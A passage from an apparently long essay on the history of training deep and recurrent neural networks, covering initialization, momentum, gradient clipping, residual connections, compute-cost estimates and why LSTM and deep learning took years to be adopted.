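We can't tell from these figures how much of the gap comes from the error signal. In a Transformer, each position can draw directly on any earlier position, so the signal does not have to cross all the steps in between. But a Transformer also keeps a record of every earlier position, while an LSTM has to compress everything it has read into a state of fixed size, and that difference may matter just as much for predicting text. The gap is also much smaller than the exponential one between LSTM and its predecessors. An LSTM with 77 times the computation would match the Transformer at that scale, so faster hardware could still substitute for the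 better design here, though the extra computation needed rises as the target loss falls.

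## Experiments that kept the network and changed its training

LSTM bridged long time lags with a new kind of unit. From about 2010 on, researchers found that conventional networks could also bridge long lags, or be trained with many layers, if they started from better weights or used a different rule for turning gradients into weight changes. Some of these modifications take only a line or two of code. In several experiments, the same network failed with one training method and succeeded with another, using the same amount of computation.

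### Steps scaled by curvature

Martens and Sutskever (2011), in *Learning Recurrent Neural Networks with Hessian-Free Optimization*, trained a conventional recurrent network with 100 hidden units on the artificial tasks from the 1997 LSTM paper. They replaced gradient descent with a second-order method, which uses the curvature of the error surface as well as its slope.

Suppose that moving the weights a distance $\delta$ in some direction changes the output by $\epsilon\delta$, and that the output is wrong by $e$. The gradient in that direction has size $\epsilon e$, and the curvature is $\epsilon^2$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.001 and $e$ is 1, gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 moves the weights by 0.001, but the correct distance is 1,000. Dividing the gradient by the curvature gives $e/\epsilon$, which is 1,000. A weak error signal can therefore still produce a large step, as long as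 the curvature shrinks faster than the gradient.

This works only where the error surface is close to a parabola. To avoid overshooting elsewhere, second-order methods add a damping constant $\lambda$ to the curvature:

$$\text{step} = \frac{\epsilon e}{\epsilon^2+\lambda}.$$

Setting $\lambda$ to 0.01 reduces the step in the example from 1,000 to 0.1. Martens and Sutskever found that strong damping was associated with poor solutions, in which hardly any information crossed the long lag. They added a penalty on steps that change the hidden units' outputs too much, so they could keep $\lambda$ small.

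The pseudo-Newton method of 1994, which used only each weight's own curvature, had limited success. A recurrent weight acts at every time step, so its gradient and its curvature both mix strong recent signals with weak distant ones. Separating them requires the curvature of combinations of weights, and for 10,000 weights the full matrix of curvatures (the Hessian) has 100 million entries. The "Hessian-free" method works without writing out this matrix, because it needs only the product of a curvature matrix with a list of numbers, which takes about as much computation as a gradient. Pascanu and colleagues suspected that the method succeeds because long-range and short-range contributions usually point in nearly perpendicular directions when there are many weights, though nothing guarantees this.

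Martens and Sutskever trained networks on sequences of 30 to 200 steps, and counted a run as a failure if it used more than 50,000 batches of 1,000 sequences. The networks learned tasks that gradient descent was known to fail on, although some random starting weights still led to failure. The method needed considerably more computation than LSTM on these tasks. But on more natural data, the conventional network had lower errors than an LSTM with about the same number of weights. Its error was 22 against 35 at predicting videos of bouncing balls, and 22 against 41 at predicting speech signals. The LSTMs took at least as long to train.

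### Starting weights and momentum

Two years later, most of this machinery proved unnecessary. In *On the importance of initialization and momentum in deep learning*, Sutskever, Martens and colleagues (2013) trained the same kind of network, with 100 tanh units, by gradient descent with momentum. They gave each hidden unit connections from 15 others and scaled the recurrent weight matrix so that its largest eigenvalue had an absolute value of 1.1. Below 1, the network tends to lose information about its input quickly, and far above 1, its state becomes chaotic and its gradients explode. At 1.1, the state oscillates gently and the gradients explode only slightly, if at all.

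Momentum adds a fraction $\mu$ of the previous weight change to each new one. If $\mu$ is 0.995 and the gradient keeps pointing the same way, the changes build up to 200 times a single step. Sutskever and colleagues did best with a variant by Yurii Nesterov, which measures the gradient at the point where momentum alone would carry the weights. Every network in this table had 50,000 updates, each based on 100 sequences:

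| Task | Steps | Ignoring the hidden state | No momentum | μ = 0.9 | μ = 0.98 | μ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | 80 | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.00025 |
| Multiplying | 80 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.0013 |
| Memorizing 5 bits | 200 | 2.5 | 1.27 | 1.02 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Memorizing 10 symbols | 80 | 8.0 | 5.37 | 2.77 | 0.014 | 0.00005 |

The first two rows give the fraction of wrong answers. The other two seem to give the average number of wrong symbols, since guessing would get 2.5 of 5 bits wrong. With strong momentum, the network nearly always succeeded at 80 steps but still made errors at 200.

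A faster computer could provide some of the benefit of momentum. In theory, if the largest curvature near the solution is $R$ times the smallest, momentum reduces the number of steps by a factor of about $\sqrt{R}$. If $R$ is 10,000, plain gradient descent would take about as long on a computer a hundred times faster.

Sutskever and colleagues found that momentum could not train badly initialized networks, and they concluded that earlier attempts had probably failed because of poor initialization. On tasks with many irrelevant inputs, large initial input weights allowed those inputs to overwrite the stored information, and training ended in a very poor solution. Very small initial input weights made learning much slower. If the output bias started at zero instead of at the average of the target values, the network first learned to produce that average by making its hidden state constant.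 This removed the oscillations that could have carried information across the lag.

### Clipping an exploding gradient

Starting weights that preserve the signal also bring a network closer to the point where gradients explode. Pascanu and colleagues dealt with this by clipping, which limits the size of the gradient just before each update. The computer squares all the numbers in the gradient $g$, adds them up and takes the square root to get its length, $\lVert g\rVert$. If the length exceeds a chosen threshold $\theta$, the computer shrinks the whole gradient to that length:

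$$g \leftarrow \frac{\theta}{\lVert g\rVert}\,g.$$

Otherwise it leaves the gradient alone. The direction stays the same in either case.

Suppose a single linear unit starts at 1 and multiplies its state by $w$ for 50 steps, with a target of 1. At $w = 1.1$, the final state is 117, and the gradient of half the squared error is about 620,000. A learning rate of 0.01 would change the weight from 1.1 to about −6,200. Clipping the gradient to a threshold of 1 changes the weight from 1.1 to 1.09 instead, a small step in the right direction. At $w = 0.5$, however, the gradient has a magnitude of about 9 × 10⁻¹⁴, far below the threshold, so clipping has no effect.

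Clipping works because of the shape of the error surface. Pascanu and colleagues argued that where the gradient explodes, the curvature usually does too, so the surface has a steep wall beside a wide, gently sloping region. An unclipped step at the wall moves the weights far away and can undo earlier learning, while a clipped step moves them back into the gently sloping region. *Advances in Optimizing Recurrent Networks* (2012) describes clipping as a very simple form of second-order optimization, because it shortens steps where the curvature is large.

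Vanishing gradients have no equally simple cure. Scaling up a small gradient fails, as raising the learning rate does, because recent contributions still outweigh distant ones. A program also cannot simply strengthen every weak long-range signal. *Natural Language Understanding with Distributed Representation* (2015) points out that a derivative near zero may mean either that the output really does not depend on the early input or that the weights are badly set, and that the two cases cannot be distinguished from the derivative alone.

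Pascanu and colleagues tested clipping on a task in which a network with 50 hidden units has to report the order of two symbols in a long sequence. Clipping raised the success rate on short sequences, but beyond 20 steps gradient descent failed with or without it. They then added a penalty for any change in the length of the error signal $\delta_k$ on its way back:

$$\Omega = \sum_k\left(\frac{\lVert\delta_k\rVert}{\lVert\delta_{k+1}\rVert}-1\right)^2.$$

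With clipping and this penalty together, every run succeeded on sequences of up to 200 steps, and the trained network also handled sequences twice that long. The penalty sometimes has to oppose the ordinary gradient, because a network that becomes more sensitive to early inputs at first responds to irrelevant ones too, which raises its error. The combination also solved most of the other artificial tasks from 1997. On the hardest, in which only the last of many random symbols is predictable, one run in eight succeeded.

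On real data, clipping accounted for most of the improvement. When the network predicted the next character of English text, clipping lowered the error on new text from 1.50 to 1.42 bits per character, and adding the penalty lowered it only to 1.41. Clipping also allowed a learning rate ten times higher. The penalty helped more when the network predicted the fifth character ahead, a task in which distant characters matter more. There it lowered the error from 3.89 to 3.74 bits per character.

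Clipping is still in use. *FlashRNN* (2024) presents a software library for recurrent networks with an option to clip part of the gradient after each time step, though the paper describes exploding gradients as rarely a limitation in practice.

### Identity starting weights

Le, Jaitly and Hinton (2015), in *A Simple Way to Initialize Recurrent Networks of Rectified Linear Units*, used an even simpler initialization. They used rectified linear units and set the recurrent weight matrix to the identity, so each unit starts with a weight of 1 to itself and 0 to every other unit. The network is therefore initially close to a set of Hochreiter's linear memory units without gates, and the error signal passes back unchanged through every active unit.

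In one test, networks with 100 units had to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, receiving one pixel at a time over 784 steps. Le and colleagues tried the same nine learning rates and four clipping thresholds for every design and allowed up to a million updates. The network that started from the identity had an error rate of 3%. The same rectified units failed with ordinary random starting weights, so changing the response function was not enough. At the learning rate and clipping threshold that worked best for the identity start, no weight could move by more than 0.01 in a million updates, so the trained weights were still very close to their starting values.

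An LSTM had an error of 34% on this task, but Le and colleagues had not tuned it much and thought a better-tuned one might outperform the network with the identity start. On the adding problem, the network with the identity start learned about as well as an LSTM over 150 to 400 steps, with roughly a quarter of the computation per step. Conventional tanh networks failed at 200 steps and beyond with every setting the researchers tried.

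Starting from the identity matrix is not always a good choice. In speech recognition, where neighbouring inputs are similar and long memory is of little use, it slowed learning and sometimes made training diverge. Multiplying the identity by 0.01 solved this. *Improving performance of recurrent neural network with relu nonlinearity* (2015) suggests that starting from the identity makes training sensitive to the choice of settings. In its test of recognising human actions in video, the identity start reached 67% accuracy, compared with 75% for a different starting matrix and 79% for LSTM.

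### Making the starting weights 1.7 times larger

For feedforward networks, the smallest effective change was a different range for the starting weights. Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, worked out what the usual range did to the error signal. If the weights are independent with mean 0, the variances of the contributions from the $n$ units that a unit feeds add up. The slope of a tanh unit is about 1 near zero, so one layer back multiplies the variance of the signal by

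$$n\,\mathrm{Var}(w).$$

Researchers usually drew the weights of a unit with $n$ inputs uniformly between $-1/\sqrt{n}$ and $1/\sqrt{n}$, which gave the weights a variance of $1/(3n)$. Each layer therefore cut the signal's variance to a third and its typical size to 58%.

To keep the size constant, $n\,\mathrm{Var}(w)$ has to equal 1. The same argument applies to the forward pass, except that $n$ is then the number of units in the layer below. When the two layers differ in size, both conditions cannot hold at once, so the Xavier rule is a compromise:

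$$\mathrm{Var}(w) = \frac{2}{n_{\text{in}}+n_{\text{out}}}.$$

For layers of 1,000 units, this widens the range from ±0.032 to ±0.055. In other words, it multiplies every starting weight by about 1.7.

They checked the argument on networks with up to five hidden layers of 1,000 units each. Each layer multiplied signals by about 0.5 on average with the old range and about 0.8 with the new one. After five layers, about 3% of a signal would remain with the old range and 33% with the new one.

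With the old range, the error signal at the start of training shrank toward the input, as expected, but surprisingly, the gradients of the weights were about the same size in every layer. A weight's gradient depends on both the error signal and the output at the weight's sending end. The outputs shrink in the opposite direction, toward the top of the network, so the two effects cancel. But each additional layer makes all the gradients smaller. During training, the gradients in different layers soon came to differ in size, especially with the old range.

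These are the error rates on new images for networks with five hidden layers:

| Units and starting range | Artificial shapes | MNIST digits | CIFAR-10 photographs | Small ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, old range | 82.6% | 2.21% | 57.3% | 70.7% |
| Tanh, old range | 27.2% | 1.76% | 55.9% | 70.6% |
| Tanh, new range | 15.6% | 1.64% | 52.9% | 68.6% |

The logistic networks learned almost nothing about the nine classes of artificial shapes. Early in training, the outputs of their last hidden layer dropped to nearly 0, where the logistic function's slope is tiny. With continued training by the same method, a network with four hidden layers eventually recovered, but one with five never did.

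Sutskever and colleagues saw an equally sharp limit in autoencoders, networks that learn to compress images and reconstruct them. Their autoencoders had 7 to 11 layers of logistic units. On one set of images, the training error was 0.074 after 750,000 updates with their standard starting weights, and 0.083 with weights twice as large. With weights half as large, it stayed at 16. Halving the weights roughly halves the gradient each layer passes back, so after ten layers the gradient is up to a thousand times weaker. They did not test whether a thousand times as many updates would have made up for the weaker gradient.

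### Plain networks of 10,000 layers

The most extreme result of this kind came from Xiao, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs*. They trained convolutional networks, in which each unit takes input from a small patch of an image and the same weights are used at every position. Their networks had tanh units and none of the usual aids for training very deep networks.

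In a very wide random network, each layer multiplies the variance of the error signal by

$$\chi = \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\tanh'(h)^2\big],$$

where $\sigma_w^2$ is the total variance of the weights into a unit and $h$ is the unit's random total input. Gradients vanish if $\chi$ is below 1 and explode if it is above 1. Xiao and colleagues confirmed this in a network of 100 layers by raising $\sigma_w^2$ from 1.0 to 4.25, which turned exponential decay into exponential growth.

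Setting $\chi$ to exactly 1 was not enough for very deep networks, because it preserves only the average size of a signal, and the differences between directions multiply over thousands of layers. Orthogonal starting weights avoid this. Xiao and colleagues trained a 4,000-layer network on MNIST, starting from either orthogonal weights or ordinary random weights with the same variance. The network reached 95% accuracy after 10,000 updates with orthogonal weights, but was still below 60% after 90,000 updates with ordinary ones.

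In a network that processes images, if the starting weights are spread evenly over each patch, every layer blends neighbouring positions, and spatial detail fades after many layers. Xiao and colleagues therefore set all the starting weights to zero except those at the centre of the patch. A 10,000-layer network started this way reached 99% accuracy on MNIST and 82% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. It needed no more passes through the training images than a 1,250-layer network, though each pass took longer.

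The extra layers did not make the network more accurate. A 50-layer version that kept the images at a higher resolution reached 89.9% on CIFAR-10. Xiao and colleagues found that accuracy on new images stopped improving once networks had tens or hundreds of layers. They concluded that structural features such as shortcuts between layers probably do more than make training easier.

### Healthy gradients and worse training

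By 2015, researchers could train networks with tens of layers, but they met a different difficulty. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, trained plain convolutional networks of 18 and 34 layers on 1.28 million photographs from ImageNet. The 34-layer network had a higher error throughout training, even on its training photographs, so overfitting was not the cause. It could have done at least as well as the 18-layer network by copying that network's layers and having its extra layers pass their input on unchanged, but gradient descent did not find such a solution.

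Vanishing gradients were probably not the cause. The networks used batch normalization, which rescales each unit's values to a standard mean and variance over a batch of examples. He and colleagues also checked that the gradients had healthy sizes. They suspected that deep plain networks might converge exponentially slowly for some other reason. If so, faster computers would again add only a fixed number of layers for each doubling of speed.

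Their remedy was to add the input of every pair of layers to its output:

$$y = F(x) + x.$$

To pass $x$ on unchanged, the layers only have to learn to output zero. These shortcuts, called residual connections, add no weights and almost no computation:

| Layers | Plain network, error on new images | With shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 | 28.54% | 25.03% |

The shortcuts made hardly any difference to the final error at 18 layers. The 34-layer network did worse than the 18-layer one without shortcuts but better with them, and He and colleagues went on to train a network of 152 layers.

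Xiao and colleagues' results with plain networks do not necessarily contradict this, because the two sets of experiments differed in the response function, the starting weights and the difficulty of the task. The size of a gradient also does not show how evenly a network treats different directions, which made a large difference at 4,000 layers. Uneven treatment could also have slowed the plain 34-layer network, but He and colleagues did not report measuring it.

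Later work found the same pattern in other settings. In the simplified networks of *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019), going from 32 to 44 layers made the training error about 3.5 times worse without residual connections and 1.5 times worse with them. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) proposes that each kind of network has a best ratio of depth to width, and that residual connections raise that ratio.

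*Machine learning development for quantum computing and neutrino physics* (2026) describes residual connections as a routine way to train networks with hundreds of layers, and notes that very deep plain networks still often get worse with depth. It attributes this to vanishing and exploding gradients, which is hard to reconcile with the healthy gradients that He and colleagues measured. Researchers can now prevent gradients from vanishing in very deep networks, but mainly by changing their structure, and they still disagree about why plain networks get worse with depth.

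### What these experiments would have cost in 1991

Scaling a network's starting weights or clipping its gradients would have added almost no computation to that needed for training. Any computer that could train a network in 1991 could also have made these changes.

For each example and time step, a recurrent network needs about three multiplications per weight: one for the forward pass, one to send the error signal back and one to compute the gradient. Sutskever and colleagues' network had about 10,000 weights and trained on 5 million sequences of 80 steps, or about 12 trillion multiplications in total. Suppose a workstation managed a million multiplications per second, each with its addition. That is generous for the 1-MIPS computers Moravec described, which would have needed several instructions for each. One run would then have taken almost five months, compared with a week for Hochreiter's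 longest runs. The same assumptions give these rough figures for other experiments:

| Experiment | Multiplications | Time at a million per second |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, adding problem, 100 steps | 2 × 10⁹ | 35 minutes |
| Tanh network with momentum, adding problem, 80 steps | 1.2 × 10¹³ | 5 months |
| Identity start, digits pixel by pixel, a million updates | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 12 years |
| Five hidden layers of 1,000 units, digits, 5 million updates | 7 × 10¹⁴ | 23 years |
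| 10,000-layer network, one pass through 50,000 digits | 10¹⁶ | 340 years |

A workstation ten times faster could have finished the momentum run in two weeks. A network with 20 units instead of 100 would have taken about a week even on the slower machine, though Sutskever and colleagues did not test whether a network that small would learn the task. The larger feedforward networks could not have been trained at the time, and the 10,000-layer network has about 1.5 billion weights, far more than any workstation then could store.

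On the adding problem, LSTM used about 6,000 times less computation than the conventional network with good starting weights and momentum. The ratio is uncertain because the conventional network was given a fixed 50,000 updates and may have learned the task sooner. But it suggests that on slow computers, LSTM would have taken much less time, even though it was the larger change of method.

Finding the right settings would have taken more computing than using them. For each task, Sutskever and colleagues compared seven momentum settings, each with four learning rates and up to four random starts, for a total of up to 112 runs. These would have taken more than 40 years on the slower workstation. They also had to find suitable values for the largest eigenvalue and the input weights. This supports the indirect reading of Moravec's thesis, that a computer of 1991 could have run the improved method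 on a small network, but researchers needed much faster computers to find by trial and error which starting weights and settings worked.

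## The historical record of faster computers and better methods

At least one kind of deep network already worked when Hochreiter wrote his thesis, and it ran on the same family of Sun workstations. In 1989, Yann LeCun's group at AT&T Bell Laboratories trained a network with four hidden layers to read handwritten digits from US mail.

### A deep network that worked in 1989

LeCun, Boser and colleagues, in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, trained a network on 7,291 handwritten and 2,549 printed digits. Training took 30 passes through these images, or about three days on a SPARCstation 1, and the network then misread 3.4% of new digits. Karpathy, in *Deep Neural Nets*, calls the group's previous version, which had about 1,000 units, the earliest real-world use he knows of for a network trained end to end by backpropagation.

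The network was convolutional. Its first hidden layer had 2,304 units in four square grids, called feature maps. Each unit took its input from a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, and all 576 units in a map used the same 26 weights, including the bias, so each map detected one feature at every position in the image. The next layer averaged the outputs in blocks of four, which halved the resolution. Another pair of layers did the same with 12 maps, and ten output units connected to every unit in the last of these layers. The network had 98,442 connections but only 2,578 different weights.

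Le Cun and colleagues chose this design to make the network accurate on new images. Connecting every unit of the first hidden layer to all 256 pixels of a digit would have taken about 590,000 weights, far too many to determine from fewer than 10,000 examples. They did not mention vanishing gradients, but the design probably helped with that problem too.

A shared weight's gradient is the sum of the contributions from every place the network uses it. With 576 positions, the total is about 24 times a single contribution if the signs are random, and 576 times if the signs all agree. That could make up for between two and five layers that each cut the error signal to a quarter. The copies in a convolutional layer all lie at the same depth, but those in a recurrent network lie at different depths, so sharing makes the problem worse there because contributions from recent time steps outweigh those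 from distant ones.

The network also had few weights to learn near the input. Going by the description of the layers, 1,930 of its 2,578 weights led directly to the output units, where the error signal is strongest. Bengio noted in 2009 that a convolutional network does fairly well even if its first layers keep their random weights, though it is less accurate than a fully trained one. It still does better than a trained, fully connected network. A weak gradient in its first layers therefore does limited damage. Bengio also suggested that units with few inputs keep the error signal from spreading too thinly, but nobody had tested this, and he pointed out that sparse random connections alone do not make a deep network trainable.

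The same method kept working as computers improved. *Deep Learning for Generic Object Recognition* (LeCun, 2006) presented a convolutional network with 3.9 million connections, about forty times as many as in 1989. The network sorted pairs of stereo photographs of toys into five categories and got 5.8% wrong, compared with 11.6% for a support vector machine, the most popular alternative to neural networks at the time. When the toys appeared against cluttered backgrounds, the network got 7.8% wrong and the support vector machine got 43.3% wrong.

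Convolutional networks therefore fit the direct reading of Moravec's thesis well. They also pass McCarthy's test, since they solved a small version of the problem on a slow machine long before they solved larger ones. But they had their special structure from the start, so their success does not show that faster computers could have replaced that structure.

### Plain networks on graphics processors

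A better test of brute force would use a network without this structure. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) asked whether deep, fully connected networks do not work at all or "just need more training time". They trained five of them on the MNIST digits by ordinary backpropagation, without convolution, momentum or pretraining of single layers. A graphics card ran the forward and backward passes 40 times faster than the computer's main processor.

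| Hidden layers | Weights | Training time | Error on new digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 million | 23 hours | 0.49% |
| 3 | 3.3 million | 44 hours | 0.46% |
| 4 | 6.7 million | 67 hours | 0.41% |
| 5 | 12.1 million | 115 hours | 0.35% |
| 9 | 8.9 million | 108 hours | 0.44% |

The network with five hidden layers beat the previous best results, 0.39% and 0.40%, which came from convolutional networks. Training it without the graphics card would have taken about six months. The training required more than 10¹⁵ weight updates, so a workstation that managed a million multiplications per second would have needed about a century. Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software", though they expected methods combining both to prevail in the future.

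They added more varied training data as well as computing power. Before each pass, their program rotated, stretched and distorted all 60,000 training images afresh, so the network rarely trained on the same image twice. Otherwise a network with 12 million weights could easily have memorised them. They did not report how the networks did without the distortions, but earlier results suggest a large effect. In 2003, distorting the images had cut the error of a network with a single hidden layer of 800 units from 1.60% to 0.70%. The distortions only help in a long training run, so in this case the benefit of more data depended on more computation.

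The networks' initial weights were also well scaled. They lay between −0.05 and 0.05, close to the range of ±0.055 that the Xavier rule, published the same year, gives for layers of 1,000 units. The response function was a stretched tanh with a slope of 1.14 at zero, so each layer of 1,000 units would have multiplied the typical size of the error signal by at most about 1.04 at the start of training. With logistic units and the same weights, the factor would have been at most 0.23. Over the eight steps between the first and last of nine hidden layers, the error signal could therefore become about 190,000 times smaller with logistic units than with the stretched tanh, whereas the graphics card provided a 40-fold speedup.

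None of these ingredients was new, since the stretched tanh came from LeCun's work in the 1990s. The experiment is strong evidence that researchers by then had a method that could train a plain network with five hidden layers, but lacked the speed to train one for long enough. Whether they lacked the speed depends on the accuracy they wanted. The networks got below 1% error in less than two hours, or about three days on the main processor, so speed mattered most for removing the last fraction of a percent of error.

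The evidence for greater depth is weaker. The network with nine hidden layers did worse than the one with five after nearly as much training, though it also had fewer weights. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011), in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs*, lowered the error further, to 0.31%, by combining the answers of several plain networks. This used more computation, but the error signal did not have to cross more layers.

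Schmidhuber co-wrote both papers, but in 2014 he was more guarded about hardware. In *Deep Learning in Neural Networks*, he listed the million-fold gain in computing power among the ways of "partially overcoming" the problem, and added that it "does not really overcome the problem in a fundamental way". He gave no calculation for the million-fold figure. The two digit-recognition experiments allow a rough check. During training, LeCun's workstation of 1989 processed about 110,000 connections per second, and the graphics card of 2010 processed up to 5 billion, or 45,000 times as many. This ratio is not directly comparable with Schmidhuber's figure, because the programs and networks were different and graphics cards became faster between 2010 and 2014.

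Schmidhuber's conclusion hardly depends on which speed-up estimate is right. If each layer passes on a quarter of the error signal, a million-fold speed-up allows ten more layers, and a 45,000-fold speed-up allows between seven and eight.

### Training one layer at a time

A training method revived interest in deep networks before graphics cards became common in the field. In 2006, Hinton and his colleagues showed that they could train a deep network if they first trained its layers one by one, a procedure called pretraining. The name "deep learning" came into use at about the same time.

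Hinton's *How to do backpropagation in a brain* describes training a network one layer at a time. The first layer learns features of the images that are good at reconstructing the pixels. The computer then treats this layer's outputs as if they were pixels and trains a second layer to reconstruct them, and so on for each higher layer. None of this requires labels. Finally, ordinary backpropagation adjusts the whole network to the task, starting from the weights the layers have already learned.

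This avoids the vanishing gradient during most of the preparation, because each layer learns from its own reconstruction error, which does not cross the layers above. Hinton's group built the layers from restricted Boltzmann machines, pairs of layers whose units switch on and off at random with learned probabilities. Bengio's group obtained similar effects with autoencoders. The original experiments ran on an ordinary Xeon processor, so this advance did not depend on graphics cards.

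Schmidhuber regards his 1991 history compression as an earlier version of the same idea for sequences. According to Schmidhuber (2019), in *Deep Learning*, it solved tasks more than 1,000 steps deep by 1993, on computers about a million times slower per dollar than those of around 2020. History compression requires predictable input, so it was not a general solution, but this new method achieved great depth with very little hardware.

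How much pretraining contributed is harder to say. LeCun collected these error rates on MNIST in August 2006:

| Network | Original images | Distorted images added |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer of 800 units | 1.60% | 0.70% |
| Two hidden layers, no pretraining | 1.53% | not given |
| Fully connected, pretrained | 0.95% | not given |
| Convolutional (LeNet-6) | 0.70% | not given |
| Convolutional, first layer pretrained | 0.60% | 0.38% |

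Pretraining seems to have cut the error of fully connected networks by more than a third, although the networks also differed in size. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* gives the published error for a pretrained network as 1.2%, which would make the gain smaller. Without any pretraining, convolution reduced the error more, and so did distorted images on a network with only one hidden layer. Pretraining the convolutional network's first layer lowered its error by 0.1 percentage points, and adding distorted images lowered it by another 0.22 points.

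In 2006 LeCun still expected the solution to be an algorithm that "seamlessly blends supervised and unsupervised learning", as he put it on his last slide. Within a few years, most researchers training networks on labelled images did so without unsupervised learning. In 2010 Cireşan and colleagues beat a record held by a pretrained convolutional network, and Schmidhuber says his own laboratory moved from pretraining to purely supervised training between 2006 and 2011. Hinton has since compared Boltzmann machines to an enzyme, which helps a reaction over a barrier but need not be part of the result.

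Faster hardware was only part of the reason that plain backpropagation replaced pretraining, a more elaborate method. Researchers had also found good ways to initialize a deep network with less computation, such as the wider range of initial weights that Glorot and Bengio proposed in 2010. Larger sets of labelled images further reduced the need for pretraining. Cireşan and colleagues thought it promising mainly for small training sets, where a network has few labels to learn from.

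After that, the effects of the different advances are almost impossible to separate. In 2012 Hinton's group won the ImageNet contest in image recognition with an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry, according to slides from the University of Waterloo. Their network combined convolution, rectified linear units, graphics processors and more than a million labelled photographs. The result shows how well these worked together, but the contest did not test any of them alone.

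### The long delay before LSTM came into wide use

LSTM had solved the problem of long time lags on small tasks by 1997, yet it took another 18 years to reach a large number of users. Schmidhuber dates the main steps, and *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* adds some of the results:

| Year | Change of method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | First technical report | Failed peer review |
| 1997 | Journal article | Long lags on artificial tasks |
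| 1999–2000 | Forget gate | |
| 2003 | | About as good as the standard method on spoken digits |
| 2005 | Reading each sequence in both directions; full backpropagation through time | |
| 2006 | Connectionist temporal classification | |
| 2007 | | Better than the standard method at spotting keywords in speech |
| 2009 | | Won three handwriting competitions |
| 2013 | | Best result on a standard test of recognising speech sounds |
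| 2015 | | Speech recognition on Google's Android phones |
| 2016–2017 | | Google's and Facebook's translation services |

The standard method in speech recognition was the hidden Markov model, which treats speech as a series of hidden states that each produce sounds with certain probabilities.

Schmidhuber says the delay occurred because the results took a while to sink in and "compute still had to get 1000 times cheaper". Deutsche Telekom's *Video-Interview with Prof. Jürgen Schmidhuber, often described as the father of AI* gives his rule of thumb that computing becomes ten times cheaper every five years. By that rule, a thousandfold drop takes 15 years, which fits the time between the first speech experiments of the early 2000s and the translation services. If a company could train a network in two weeks in 2016, the same run would have taken 38 years on equally expensive equipment 15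 years earlier. The rule and the thousandfold figure both come from Schmidhuber, so neither is independent evidence for the other. Still, hardware must explain a good part of the delay, because the networks of 1997 were far too small for translation.

Running a trained network for millions of users also takes a great deal of computing. Schmidhuber reports that by 2016 LSTM used more than a quarter of the computing power that Google's data centres devoted to running neural networks. Some of the delay may therefore have come from the computing needed to offer such a service, even after training had become practical.

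The method also improved as computers got faster. Connectionist temporal classification removed a practical obstacle to using LSTM for speech. A recording has many more time steps than the sentence has letters, and an ordinary transcript does not show where each sound begins. Researchers therefore had to align the transcript with the recording before they could train a network to label every step. Connectionist temporal classification instead trains the network to make the correct sequence of labels as probable as possible, and the network learns the alignment during training. This allowed researchers to use recordings with ordinary transcripts, which increased the supply of usable data.

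It is hard to know how long LSTM would have taken to succeed if more data had been available earlier. The keyword and handwriting results show that it was already competitive on some real tasks by 2007 and 2009, with the data and computers of those years. On larger tasks, a network with more weights generally needs more examples as well as more computation, and both became cheaper over the same period.

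The speech and translation services that Google and Facebook introduced between 2015 and 2017 used LSTM, although conventional recurrent networks could have been trained on the same computers and data. If slow computers had been the only obstacle, conventional networks should have benefited at least as much from faster ones, since they need less computation per unit. This was not a controlled comparison, and Martens and Sutskever had shown in 2011 that a conventional network could do better than LSTM on some data. Still, the pattern fits the 1997 experiments, in which extra computation helped a network with memory cells much more than one without them.

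Neither hardware nor data explains why reviewers rejected LSTM in 1995. In a podcast, Hochreiter looked back on the difficulty of getting the work recognised (Eye on AI, 2025). Few people worked on neural networks in those years, which would have limited the use of LSTM even with faster computers. The 18 years between LSTM's publication and its use on Google's phones are therefore an upper limit on how long slow hardware delayed it.

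### How the participants explain the revival

In *The ups and downs of back propagation*, Hinton rejected the view, popular in the 1990s, that backpropagation could not make use of many layers. He said researchers had abandoned backpropagation because "computers were too slow and data sets were too small", with labelled data sets hundreds of times too small, and he called this "a practical limitation not a theoretical one".

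To illustrate this, Hinton showed the record of a 1995 bet. Larry Jackel, who co-wrote the 1989 paper on digit recognition, bet that by 2000 there would be a theory of why large networks trained by backpropagation work well on large data sets. Vladimir Vapnik, the leading proponent of support vector machines, bet that by 2005 nobody would be using such networks. Hinton's point was that both were wrong, because the networks had been too small.

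But in the same lecture Hinton also blames initial weights that were too small, a cause he leaves out of his closing summary. In the version of his list on the University of Waterloo slides, the datasets were thousands of times too small. Two of the four items on that list, the initial weights and the response function, are faults of method that a faster computer would not have corrected, so his detailed account is more balanced than his conclusion.

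Others who built computers or networks at the time also remember computers being too slow. In a Web of Stories interview, the founder of Thinking Machines, which made highly parallel computers, says people tried neural networks on its machine, but it was "thousands of times too slow to really make it work". In the Deutsche Telekom interview, Schmidhuber says of the 1990s that "computing power was so weak that we were forced to wait". He estimates that it has since improved by a factor of 10,000 or 100,000, compared with a million in his 2014 survey. Like Hinton's figures, these are order-of-magnitude estimates from memory, and none of the speakers says which task or network he has in mind.

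Bengio emphasized method more, and his explanation changed with the evidence. In 2009 he wrote that before pretraining, people had generally found deep networks too difficult to train, with the notable exception of convolutional networks. A year later, he and Glorot traced much of the difficulty to the activation function and the range of the initial weights. Both explanations concern method, but the second calls for a much smaller change than adding pretraining.

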